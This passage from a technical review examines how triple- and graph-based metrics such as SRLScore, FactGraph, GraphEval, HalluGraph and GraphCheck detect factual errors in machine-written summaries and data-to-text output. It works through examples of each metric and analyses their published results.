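Both versions rank the systems in the same order as the human raters, while ROUGE ranks the most faithful system last. However, the comparison covers only three systems, and FASum may have an advantage because it builds its summaries from the same kind of triples that the metric counts. Zhu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.43 between the matching rate and the human ratings, but they do not say which version they used.

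The first rate ignores roughly 34% of triples for UniLM, 40% for Seq2Seq and 29% for FASum, as estimated by dividing the second rate by the first. The choice of formula therefore determines whether about a third of the triples count.

Neither version handles misses properly. The first lets invented facts through, and the second penalizes faithful facts that are stated in new words. Wrong hits are also unreliable. If an article quotes the police twice and the summary paraphrases one quotation, the summary's triple (police, said, ...) will share its subject and relation with a source triple but have a different object, so the metric will count an error. That may help explain why UniLM scored only 60 when human raters gave it 2.65 out of 3.

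### Adding time, place and negation

Triples often leave out part of a fact. For example, (Holm, gave, a medal) omits who received the medal, and when and where. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) introduced SRLScore, which replaces triples with tuples of seven slots: agent (who or what acts), negation, relation, patient (who or what is acted on), recipient, time and location.

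Software for semantic role labelling fills these slots for each verb in the summary and the source. The roles depend on meaning, not word order. In both "the company sued the bank" and "the bank was sued by the company", the company is the agent, so a faithful change from active to passive no longer lowers the summary's score.

SRLScore compares each summary tuple with every source tuple and keeps the best match. The support for a summary tuple is

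sum of (weight × similarity) over its filled slots ÷ sum of the weights of those slots

and the final score is the average over all the summary's tuples. By default, all seven weights are equal. Suppose the source is "Holm gave Dahl a medal in Port Ellery on Tuesday", and the summary is "Holm gave Dahl a medal on Monday".

| Slot | Source | Summary | Similarity (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Holm | Holm | 1 |
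| Negation | none | none | not counted |
| Relation | gave | gave | 1 |
| Patient | a medal | a medal | 1 |
| Recipient | Dahl | Dahl | 1 |
| Time | on Tuesday | on Monday | 0 |
| Location | in Port Ellery | none | not counted |

The score is 4/5, or 0.80, whereas the triple alone would have scored 1.0. Leaving out the place does not lower the score, nor should it, because a summary may omit details.

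But the same rule makes the formula miss dropped negations. If the source is "The mayor has not resigned" and the summary is "The mayor has resigned", the formula skips the negation slot because it is empty in the summary. The agent and the relation match, so the false summary scores 1.0. Adding a "not" that the source lacks does fill the slot and lowers the score to 2/3.

The researchers tested SRLScore on SummEval and on two sets of news summaries that Wang and colleagues collected, 235 from CNN/Daily Mail and 239 from XSum. They also tested simpler versions, including one that imitates Goodrich and colleagues' filter but uses the new extraction software and compares summaries with the source. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of single summaries.

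| Version | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Three slots, with the filter | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Three slots, every fact scored | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Seven slots | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Seven slots, pronouns resolved | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The four extra slots helped on all three sets, but on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and SummEval, most of the improvement came from scoring every fact. This is the best evidence that the filter is a mistake, at least for comparisons with a source.

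Resolving pronouns means working out, for example, that "she" is Ida Holm and adding a tuple with her name. This step helped only on XSum and raised the processing time from 2.4 to 19.3 seconds per summary. The researchers found no significant difference between SRLScore and the other specialised metrics they tried, which they attribute to the small number of rated summaries.

Partial matching causes some of SRLScore's mistakes. In one example, the source reports that "former England fast bowler Chris Tremlett" has announced his retirement, and the summary attributes this to "former England seamer James Tremlett". Human raters gave the summary 0, but SRLScore gave it 0.87. Counting shared words reproduces this figure. Three of the five words in the summary's agent slot also appear in the source's, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The other two slots match perfectly, so the average is (0.6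 + 1 + 1)/3. Correcting the first name would raise the score only to 0.93. "Seamer" is a harmless synonym for a kind of fast bowler, but it lowers the score as much as the wrong name does, just as in ROUGE.

SRLScore can also score accurate summaries much too low. One source reported that the head of the advertising group Dentsu was "to step down" after an employee's suicide. The summary said "resign" and "killed herself". Human raters gave it full marks, but its SRLScore was 0.10.

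People tend to reject a summary once they find one false statement, while SRLScore gives credit for everything that matches. The researchers suggest copying the human approach, but note that this would need very accurate extraction, because a single extraction error would cause a good summary to be rejected.

### Graphs of sentence meaning

A triple can also omit words that change the status of an event. *FACTGRAPH* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an article reports that Donald Trump "has considered firing" special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary has Trump saying he "will fire" Mueller. A simple extractor could produce (Trump, fire, Mueller) from both.

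FactGraph uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a whole sentence into a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as "fire" or "consider", and the links show how they are related. The article's graph has a "consider" node above "fire", and the summary's graph doesn't.

FactGraph doesn't count matching links. It is a neural classifier that learns from examples which differences matter, and it works as follows:

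1. It selects the five source sentences most similar to the summary sentence.
2. A parser converts those sentences and the summary sentence into AMR graphs.
3. A graph encoder gives every node a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts it using the numbers of the neighbouring nodes. It combines the nodes into one list per graph and gives more weight to the source graphs most relevant to the summary.
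4. A text encoder does something similar with the ordinary words of the source and the summary.
5. A final layer combines both results and labels the summary sentence faithful or unfaithful.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 9,567 human-labelled examples from four earlier studies and kept 600 for testing. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. FactCC+ is a text-only classifier trained on the same labels and a large set of artificial errors.

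| Test summaries | FactCC+ | FactGraph |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| XSum | 58.3% | 69.9% |
| Both together | 83.9% | 87.6% |

Oddly, both classifiers do better on the combined data than on either part. A classifier can probably gain accuracy there just by recognising which collection a summary comes from, a problem that also affects pooled correlations. The separate figures better measure how well the classifiers check facts, and they also show a larger advantage for FactGraph.

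The text contributes more than the graphs, though. On 300 development examples, the graphs alone reached 77.7%, the text alone 88.4%, and both together 91.2%. Adding the graphs to the text corrected the equivalent of about eight more examples. One reason the graphs do worse alone is that AMR leaves out details such as verb tense, so "fired" and "will fire" can have the same graph.

The type of graph mattered even less. The system still reached 90.5% with triples from open extraction in place of AMR, and 90.2% with graphs of grammatical structure. A trained encoder can learn that "born in" and "is the birthplace of" are related, so it doesn't need the triples to match exactly.

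On the summaries annotated by Pagnoni and colleagues, the overlap between AMR graphs was, by itself, only weakly correlated with human judgements. The partial Pearson correlation was between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on how many source sentences the comparison covered, while ROUGE-L scored 0.13, FactCC+ 0.32 and FactGraph 0.35. FactGraph's advantage over ROUGE therefore seems to come mainly from training on human labels, with the graphs adding a little more.

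A drawback of that training is that FactGraph normally gives only a verdict on the sentence, whereas a failed triple shows the reader which fact to check. Ribeiro and colleagues also built a version that labels each link in the summary's graph and rejects the summary if any link is unfaithful, which is close to how people judge. In one summary, police ask the public to help find a woman who disappeared six years ago. This version flagged the invented "six years" and accepted the appeal for help, which the article worded very differently. On the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, it had a balanced accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 74.9% for the ordinary version. To train it, however, the researchers needed annotations of the exact words that were wrong.

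AMR parsing is also slow. Preparing 1,000 examples took 22 minutes on four GPUs, compared with just over two minutes for a system that uses only grammatical structure.

### Opinions in product reviews

Reviews mostly describe what something is like rather than who did what, so *FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) represents their facts as pairs such as (shoes, comfortable). GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, extracts the pairs from both the reviews and the summary, using one word for the subject and one for the description. It also rewrites negations, so "not fast at all" becomes "slow".

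Another model turns each pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it possible to measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. FactSim then calculates three figures:

- coverage = for each pair in the reviews, the similarity of the closest pair in the summary, averaged
- consistency = for each pair in the summary, the similarity of the closest pair in the reviews, averaged
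- FactSim = 2 × coverage × consistency ÷ (coverage + consistency)

Suppose three reviewers call some shoes comfortable and one calls them narrow, while the summary calls them comfortable and cheap. If only identical pairs counted, coverage would be 3/4, consistency 1/2 and FactSim 0.60. Comfort counts three times towards coverage because three reviewers mentioned it, so including the most common opinions raises coverage the most. But FactSim also falls when a summary omits opinions, so someone interested only in faithfulness should look at consistency alone.

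Anghinoni and Sanchez compared several sentences with "The car is fast".

| Sentence | Agrees? | FactSim | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not slow | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The car is quick | yes | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| The car is not fast | no | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| The car is slow | no | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| The car is sluggish | no | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Unlike ROUGE, FactSim ranks every true sentence above every false one. But it still gives "slow" 0.76, only 0.08 less than "quick". Models of word meaning tend to place opposites close together because the words appear in similar contexts. If a summary had ten opinions, with nine matching perfectly and one reversed but still scoring 0.76, the reversal would lower consistency by at most 0.024.

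The researchers also compared FactSim with existing human ratings of 14 systems' summaries of Yelp reviews. FactSim's scores correlated with ratings of how well the summaries reflected the reviewers' sentiments, with a Kendall's tau of 0.62 for whole systems and 0.27 for single summaries. Averaged over four rated qualities, FactSim ranked fourth of 16 metrics at both levels. None of the four was faithfulness itself, so this is only indirect evidence that FactSim detects false claims.

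In one of the paper's examples, the extraction missed a fact. A summary of eight reviews of a necklace correctly included a recommendation of the pendant. One reviewer wrote "I will recommend it to someone", and another strongly recommended it. The list of facts extracted from the reviews left this out, and Anghinoni and Sanchez present the recommendation as something the summarising model added.

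## What changes when a language model builds the graph?

Extraction with a fixed list of relations leaves out many facts, and open extraction produces triples that seldom match. A language model needs only a prompt to list the entities in a text and the relations between them. It can use any relation the text contains, and it can usually work out that "she" is Ida Holm. *ATOM* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompting also removes much of the need for hand-labeled training data.

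However, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) note in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* that extraction without a list of relations can produce nearly as many different relation names as there are links in the graph. Many newer metrics therefore compare triples by meaning, often with an entailment model, instead of looking for identical ones.

Prompting also brings new problems. Each extraction takes time and money, two runs on the same text can give different graphs, and the extractor can add facts that aren't in the text.

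### GraphEval

Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, build a graph from the summary but not from the source. Their method has three steps:

1. Claude 2, a language model from 2023, reads the summary. The prompt tells it to list the entities, merge different names for the same entity, and write the relations as triples.
2. An entailment model compares each triple with the source text and estimates the probability that the source doesn't support it.
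3. If the probability is above 0.5 for any triple, the program labels the whole summary unfaithful and shows the user the triples that failed.

The language model builds the graph from the summary alone, which is usually much shorter than the source, so extraction takes fairly little compute. The source stays as text, so the extractor can't lose any of the source's facts.

GraphEval's prompt includes the example sentence "Italy had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than China." Its triple uses the relation "had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than", which no fixed list of relations would contain. The prompt also includes a warning against splitting related information into separate triples, because that could change the meaning. A GraphEval triple is therefore closer to a short sentence than to a Wikidata entry. The method checks each triple separately and never follows links between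 them, so it makes little use of the graph's structure.

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on SummEval and on the two sets of news summaries that Wang and colleagues collected. They counted a SummEval summary as faithful only if it had the top score for consistency. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three entailment models when each summary is input whole and when it is input as triples.

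| Entailment model | Input | SummEval | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | whole summary | 66.0 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| HHEM | triples | 71.5 | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| TRUE | whole summary | 61.3 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| TRUE | triples | 72.4 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | whole summary | 74.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| TrueTeacher | triples | 79.2 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

Triples raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average, with a standard error of 1.3. SummEval dominates this average because it supplied 1,600 of the 2,074 summaries. The gain on XSum was only about half a point, probably because those summaries average 18 words and contain few facts to separate.

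### Is it the triples or the splitting?

The comparison keeps the entailment model and the source the same, so the gain must come from the extraction step. But that step both cuts the summary into pieces and writes the pieces as triples.

Splitting summaries into sentences may account for most of the gain from checking triples. Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, checked SummEval summaries sentence by sentence, after software identified what the pronouns referred to. Accuracy was 67% when the model was given each sentence alone and 70% when it was also given the sentences before and after. The published HHEM figures are 66% for whole summaries and 71.5% for triples, so checking sentences with context gives an improvement of 4 points, compared with 5.5 for triples.

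GraphEval is also stricter than the entailment model alone. Both use a cut-off of 0.5, but one bad triple out of ten is enough for GraphEval to fail a summary. If 0.5 was too lenient for whole summaries, a lower cut-off might have closed part of the gap between the two methods without any triple extraction.

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence for triples. The researchers collected 2,100 answers from seven language models, all from 2023 or earlier, on tasks that included summarisation. A language model split the answers into 11,000 triples, and people labelled each one as supported by the reference text, contradicted by it, or neither. The researchers then ran seven automatic checkers on the same answers, taken whole or split into sentences, short phrases or triples. Compared with checking whole answers, checking sentences raised the average score by about 5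 points out of 100, and checking triples raised it by about 10. Short phrases scored 3.5 points lower than sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped.

That suggests triples have an advantage of about 5 points over sentences. The test probably overstates this advantage, though, because the human labels were also for triples. If the extractor missed a false statement, nobody labelled it, and a sentence checker that caught the error would have lost points.

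### Correcting the errors

A failed triple points to a specific statement, so a program can try to repair that statement. In GraphCorrect, the method Sansford and colleagues propose, Claude 2 receives each failed triple with the source and writes a corrected triple. In a separate call, it receives the summary and both versions of the triple, and replaces only the faulty information. Neither call includes both the source and the whole summary, which is meant to stop the model from adding or dropping other material.

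Sansford and colleagues compared GraphCorrect with giving the model a single prompt to correct the summary. On the two collections of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, GraphCorrect fixed 54% to 60% of the flagged summaries, depending on the entailment model, while the single prompt fixed 39% to 53%. On XSum, GraphCorrect did better with one entailment model and slightly worse with the other two.

GraphCorrect also changed less of the text than the single prompt did. Average ROUGE-1 between the original and corrected summaries ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 for GraphCorrect and from 0.64 to 0.84 for the single prompt. ROUGE works here because the comparison is about how much of the wording was kept, not whether it is true.

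The repair rates are less certain because the same detector both flagged the summaries and checked the corrections. A rewrite that passed the entailment model's check without becoming true would count as a success, as would a needless change to a summary that was already faithful. Sansford and colleagues call the results only "believed" corrections and recommend that people check them by hand.

### Extracting triples from both texts

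Other methods turn the source into triples as well. Rashad, Zahran and colleagues (2024), in *FactAlign*, a paper from the TrustNLP workshop, match each triple in the generated text with its nearest triple in the source:

1. Software replaces pronouns with names, extracts triples from both texts, and discards any triple whose subject or object isn't a named person, organisation, location or date.
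2. A language model turns each triple into a list of numbers, as FactSim does with its pairs.
3. The program finds the closest source triple for each generated triple and calculates an alignment score, which is 1 minus the distance between them.
4. If the score is not above 0.863, the triple counts as a hallucination.
5. An entailment model then compares the hallucinated triple with every source triple. If it finds a contradiction with a score above 0.984, the hallucination is intrinsic, and otherwise it is extrinsic.

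The extractor here is an older program, not a prompted language model. The filter in the first step is strict, and of the seven triples from the museum article, it would discard the three about the repairs, including their cost.

FactAlign reached an F1 of 0.889 at finding false sentences in 238 biographies by GPT-3, compared with 0.886 for AlignScore, a trained model that needs no graph. It caught 99.2% of the false sentences, but about one in five of its warnings was wrong. When most sentences are false, a detector can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. If three quarters of the sentences were false, flagging every one would score 0.86. FactAlign is more distinctive in separating intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, which it did with an F1 of 0.825 on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated.

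Agrawal's GraphEval+ applies a similar idea to GraphEval. It extracts triples from the source and the summary, finds the source triples closest in meaning to each summary triple, and gives the entailment model only those. The aim was to avoid running the entailment model on long sources, which such models handle poorly.

The program reached a balanced accuracy of 53% on SummEval, close to guessing and far below GraphEval's 71.5%. It took about eight hours to run, while the version that checked isolated sentences took about 30 minutes. Agrawal attributes the low accuracy to the program counting every failed extraction as a hallucination.

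Facts missing from the source graph may also have contributed. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 extracted 88.6% of the claims in a text. Suppose an extractor does equally well on a source, and a faithful summary contains ten facts from it. If misses are independent, the chance that all ten are in the source graph is 0.886¹⁰, or about 30%, so about 70% of the time at least one true statement has nothing to match. GraphEval avoids this by comparing the summary's triples with the full source text.

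Triples can also lose the context that shows they agree. In one of Agrawal's examples, an output triple links a Mr Blackwell to the preservation of traditional practices. In a nearby source triple, Blackwell argues that such practices are part of the town's identity, yet the output triple scores only 0.243 out of 1 for consistency.

### HalluGraph

HalluGraph, by the consulting firm Devoteam, checks the answers of AI legal assistants. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, use a tagger to find entities and the small model Llama 3.1 8B to extract relations. They build graphs for the source documents, the user's question and the answer, then calculate three scores:

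- entity grounding (EG) = answer entities found in the source or question ÷ all entities in the answer
- relation preservation (RP) = answer relations found in the source or question ÷ all relations in the answer
- composite fidelity index (CFI) = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

An entity matches if it has the same type and the same normalised text. A relation matches if both its entities match and its label is compatible. Noël and colleagues chose a weight α of about 0.7 by testing different values on their data. If the answer contains no relations, RP is undefined and the program leaves it out.

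For the legal tests, a program generated 550 questions and answers about 25 commercial leases and another 550 about 25 appeal court opinions. Noël and colleagues then made a false version of each answer, for instance by replacing "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc." The table shows the chance that each metric scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

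| Test | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Court opinions | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Artificial texts about coral biology | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Artificial texts about economics | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

On leases, the entailment model did nearly as well without a graph. On the legal tests overall, entity grounding alone, which needs only a list of names, scored 0.87. Relation preservation alone scored 0.65, and the two combined scored 0.89, so adding relations improved on entity grounding by only 0.02.

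The way the researchers created the errors probably explains much of this. An entity check will catch an invented company, but only the relation check can detect an answer that wrongly says the landlord pays the tenant. A score of 0.65 gives little reason to trust the relation check to catch such errors.

HalluGraph also needs enough text to build a graph. On TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with texts of about 85 words, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. More than 70% of those cases gave empty or nearly empty graphs. One-sentence news summaries, which also yield few triples, could cause the same problem.

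Noël and colleagues also argue that an answer is provably grounded if its whole graph fits inside the source graph. But that fit proves only that the extracted triples match those in the source graph. If the extractor drops a "not" or an "unless" from a false answer, the answer's graph can still fit.

### One summary, two reports

Suppose a program summarises the article about the Port Ellery museum like this:

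> The city museum in Port Ellery reopened on Tuesday. The repairs cost 3 million euros. Per Dahl thanked the director, Ida Holm.

The summary's only error is that it reverses who thanked whom. The table shows how the two methods would treat the summary if extraction were perfect. The probabilities are invented but plausible.

| Triple in the summary | GraphEval: chance of being unsupported | HalluGraph: in source graph? |
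|---|---|---|
| (city museum, located in, Port Ellery) | 0.02 | yes |
| (city museum, reopened on, Tuesday) | 0.03 | yes |
| (repairs, cost, 3 million euros) | 0.04 | yes |
| (Ida Holm, director of, city museum) | 0.05 | yes |
| (Per Dahl, thanked, Ida Holm) | 0.88 | no |

GraphEval would label the summary unfaithful and show the user the triple (Per Dahl, thanked, Ida Holm). But if the entailment model failed to detect the reversal and scored the triple 0.40 instead of 0.88, the summary would pass with no warning.

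HalluGraph would find all seven entities in the source, so EG is 7/7, or 1.00. It would find four of the five relations, so RP is 0.80. With α at 0.7, the composite score is 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.94. The user would see these scores and a note that the source doesn't support the relation between Dahl and Holm.

The summary gets a high score of 0.94 even though one of its three sentences is false. If the program had replaced Per Dahl with an invented name, Eva Strand, EG would be 6/7 and the composite score 0.84, so HalluGraph penalises an invented name much more than a reversed relation. GraphEval treats both errors alike because it rejects a summary if any check fails.

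Neither report includes the correct fact, that Holm thanked Dahl. GraphCorrect would try to supply it by asking Claude 2 to correct the triple and rewrite the third sentence.

### When the extractor is wrong

All these methods assume that the triples accurately represent the text. Abolhasani and colleagues checked this by hand for TRACE-KG, their system for building graphs from technical documents. They used GPT-5 to build graphs from 25 articles and tested whether each graph contained enough information to confirm known facts from its article. It did for 91.4% of the 375 facts. They then compared 64 triples, half from successful tests and half from failed ones, with the passages that the system cited as evidence.

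| Test result | Part of the triple | Fully supported | Too general | Distorted | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact confirmed | subjects and objects | 60 of 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact confirmed | relations | 28 of 32 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fact not confirmed | subjects and objects | 54 of 64 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fact not confirmed | relations | 23 of 32 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A part is distorted if it appears in the passage but its meaning has changed, for example because the extractor dropped a condition. Distortion was more common than invention, and relations had more errors than subjects or objects. This is a problem for graph metrics, which improve on a check of names by also checking relations.

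Abolhasani and colleagues report that 91.7% of the triples' parts in the successful group were fully supported. But a triple is fully supported only if all its parts are, so between 24 and 28 of the group's 32 triples (75% to 88%) were fully supported, depending on how the errors overlap. The sample is small, and TRACE-KG has extra steps for merging entities that a simple prompt lacks.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reported better results from a larger check, of 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted for research reports. Of these, 0.65% were invented, 0.27% were distorted, and 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it. One distorted triple reversed the source's cause and effect, presenting the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in the media as worsening legal barriers for transgender people.

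The difference between these error rates matters when one bad triple can fail a summary. If a faithful summary has ten triples and every distorted or invented one triggers a warning, the 0.92% rate in *A Tale of Two Graphs* gives a 9% chance of a false alarm. The rate for relations in TRACE-KG's successful group, 2 in 32, gives a 48% chance.

Current models still make such errors. *FIRME* (2026) extracted relations from investor calls and checked whether each one came with a genuine quotation and an entity that appeared in the text. The failure rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. This check doesn't test whether the quotation supports the relation or whether the relation's direction is right, so the true error rates could be higher.

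Extractors also miss facts. If GPT-4 extracts 88.6% of a summary's claims, the other 11.4% go unchecked, so the summary can pass even if one of them is false. Smaller models can be nearly as good. Hu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to extract triples, which raised the share of claims it found from 68.2% to 84.8%. The trained model took 1.7 seconds per text, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4.

The extracted claims also vary somewhat between runs on the same text. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims from each text three times and measured the overlap between runs as the number of claims found in both runs divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.79 for texts by one model and 0.89 for texts by another. With 25 claims per run, an overlap of 0.79 means that about three claims in each run are missing from the other. Some of these may differ only in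 wording, because the comparison required exact matches.

Developers often try to reduce randomness by lowering the temperature, which controls how freely a model varies its word choice, but this may not be enough. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) fixed the temperature and still got different entities on repeated runs. Sansford and colleagues left Claude 2 at a temperature of 1, so GraphEval could produce a different result for the same summary on another run. Lairgi and colleagues had some success rewriting a document as short, single-fact statements before extracting triples. Their system was about 33% more stable than earlier ones and found about 18% more of the facts, though it requires more calls to the model.

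### Using the graph as extra evidence

Some newer systems avoid relying on the triples alone. GraphCheck, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphCheck*, designed for long documents, gives a language model both the text and the graph:

1. A language model extracts triples from the source and from the claim or summary.
2. A graph neural network, similar to FactGraph's graph encoder, turns each graph into one list of numbers.
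3. A second language model receives these lists along with the original texts, and decides in a single call whether the source supports the claim.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the second model, balanced accuracy averaged 71.1% over seven collections, compared with 65.3% for the same model without graphs. The gains were largest on news summaries, including a rise from 60.1% to 72.9% on XSum. On short public-health claims, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.6%.

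As with FactGraph, training may explain part of the improvement. The graph network learned from 14,000 artificial examples with correct labels, and Llama without graphs had no such training. A fairer test would train both versions on the same examples.

Missing triples can still cause errors in GraphCheck, even though keeping the text should protect against them. In one example, an article explains why an exam was cancelled and mentions Saturday. A small extractor left out both details, and GraphCheck gave the wrong verdict. With more complete graphs from larger models, the verdict was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that an incomplete graph of a long document can mislead the model instead of helping it.

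*CuraView* (2026), a medical system, uses a graph only to find evidence. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 most relevant entities in the graph of known facts and adds their neighbours. A language model then uses this material to check whether the sentence is a hallucination and, if so, which of seven types it is. Because the model checks the original sentence, no detail gets lost in a triple. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares names, numbers and noun phrases, but not relations, with passages from the source.

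### Are verdicts on triples easier to explain?

Developers often argue that these metrics are easier to understand than a single score. Sansford and colleagues make this claim even for cases where GraphEval is no more accurate than the entailment model alone. The claim is true in the limited sense that a user who sees (Per Dahl, thanked, Ida Holm) knows which statement to check, while a user who sees only a score of 0.94 for the whole summary does not.

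But these metrics don't fully explain the errors they locate. GraphEval doesn't show which passage of the source conflicts with the triple, and its entailment model outputs a probability without an explanation. RefChecker does distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones, and FactAlign distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. HalluGraph's messages identify a missing entity or an unsupported relation, but if the extractor has missed a fact in the source, the message will report a specific error that the summary doesn't contain.

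GraphCheck's explanations are weaker. It highlights the triples that the graph network weighted most heavily. For a claim about a Covid vaccine, these included one stating that Dr Erica Pan had recommended pausing its use. The weights show which triples influenced the numbers computed from the graph, but not why the language model, which also received the full text, produced its verdict.

There is very little evidence from users. Agrawal built a display that plots each claim by its consistency score and similarity to the source, with reliable claims in green and likely hallucinations in red. Agrawal reports positive early feedback from reviewers but gives no numbers.

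*HoT* (2025) had people check language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights on the supporting facts. Highlights made people about 15 seconds faster but also more inclined to accept an answer as correct. A display full of green triples could likewise make people more inclined to accept a summary, especially if the extractor had missed the one false statement.

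A study of triples would need to measure whether people find more errors, not just whether they like the display. *Traceable Text* (2024) has a suitable design. It tested links between phrases in a summary and passages in the source. Its 21 participants answered questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 hallucinations, and to answer correctly they had to notice where the summary and the source disagreed. Researchers could run the same test with failed triples instead of links, and include some false alarms to see whether people reject them.

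## What can be measured when the correct facts already exist as a graph?

Metrics that extract triples from a source text lose some facts and distort others. When a program writes from data, such as basketball statistics or database entries, the data can serve as the graph of correct facts, so the metric only has to extract triples from the program's text.

A gold graph also makes it easy to count omissions. Suppose a program receives the seven triples about the Port Ellery museum, with instructions to express them all, and writes this:

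> The city museum in Port Ellery reopened on Tuesday. Its director, Ida Holm, thanked the mayor.

The text states four facts, three of which are in the graph, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Its recall is 3/7, or 0.43, because it leaves out the repairs, their cost, Per Dahl's role and Holm's thanks to Dahl.

Recall is a fair measure only if the program was supposed to include every fact it was given. That was the task in the WebNLG challenges of 2017 and 2020, where programs wrote text from small sets of triples in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. But readers of a basketball report don't want every number from the game, so a missing number is an error only if someone has decided that it matters.

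### Early scores for text written from data

In 2017, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush proposed a relation score for computer-written basketball reports. Thomson and Reiter (2020) explain how it works in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. A neural model extracts facts from the report, such as a player's name with a number of points, and a program looks for each one in the game's data. The score is the share of extracted facts that match. Because it measures only precision, it doesn't penalize a report for leaving out the winner.

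The human-written reference for a table often omits some of the table's facts, so BLEU or ROUGE can penalise a program for including them. PARENT, which Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this problem. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, describe it as an F-score based on n-grams, with an entailment model that estimates whether the data support each n-gram. If the museum's data include the cost of the repairs but the reference doesn't, "3 million euros" would lower a text's ROUGE precision but shouldn't lower its PARENT score. However, short n-grams are a weak test of relations. The data support every word of "Per Dahl, the director", even though Dahl is the architect.

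### What careful readers find

To find out how many errors such scores miss, Thomson and Reiter had people mark every mistake in 21 basketball reports written by three neural systems from 2017 to 2020. Three crowd workers who followed basketball checked each report. To qualify, they had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test. Checking each report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time. The workers judged whether statements were true in the world, not whether the data supported them, so a correct guess about a team's next opponent didn't count as an error.

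They found 418 errors, about one for every 15 words. The examples in the table come from a sample report that Thomson and Reiter put together as an illustration.

| Type of error | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 59 points in the first half instead of 46 |
| Name, including days of the week | 105 | Monday instead of Wednesday |
| Other word | 80 | "out-scored", for the team with fewer points |
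| Context | 19 | wording that implies a player was on the other team |
| Uncheckable, other or no majority | 30 | a player's average for the season so far |

Thomson and Reiter then ran an extended version of the relation score on the same reports. It caught 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. It can't detect any other type, so it caught only about a quarter of all errors. Only 57% of the number errors it flagged were real. Yet systems had scored over 90% on this metric in earlier papers.

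Reports often make claims that the data don't state directly. The data gave each team's points per quarter, but the reports gave totals for the first half, which were often wrong. The systems also almost always misused "double-double", a term for a player who reaches double figures in exactly two of five statistics. Even when every fact in the graph is correct, a metric can't check either claim just by looking for a matching triple. It would have to add up the quarters or count the statistics.

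### Looking for every entity

Faille and colleagues measured omission in the WebNLG challenges with a simpler score:

entity score = graph entities mentioned in the text ÷ all entities in the graph

This check measures the share of the graph's entities that appear in the text, whereas an ordinary entity check measures whether the names in a summary appear in its source. The museum text mentions four of the graph's seven entities, so it scores 0.57.

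The difficult step is recognising when a text mentions an entity. Faille and colleagues combined an entity linker with a search for similar spellings and known synonyms, rules for dates, and software that works out what pronouns refer to. They tested this combination on 25,173 texts in which people had marked the mentions. It found 74% of the mentions, and 75% of the ones it reported were right. Counting near matches raises these figures to 82% and 83%.

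They applied the score to 25 systems. The share of a system's texts missing at least one entity ranged from 10% to 77% in 2017 and from 3% to 51% in 2020. Five of the eight systems with the highest BLEU scores in 2020 still left out an entity in 10% to 22% of their texts.

A missing entity can also reveal a false statement. One input placed a monument to the 11th Mississippi Infantry in Adams County, Pennsylvania, and added that Cumberland County lies to the north. The system's text put the monument in Cumberland County. It scored 0.75 because it mentioned three of the four entities, omitting Adams County, the correct location.

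But many of the reported omissions were false alarms. When Faille and colleagues checked some by hand, 49% of the entities reported missing from the output of one system, bt5, were actually there. If that sample is typical, bt5's true omission rate is closer to 10% than to the reported 20%. Every omission reported for RALI, a rule-based system with one of the lowest omission rates, was false, so the score is better at identifying bad systems than at ranking good ones.

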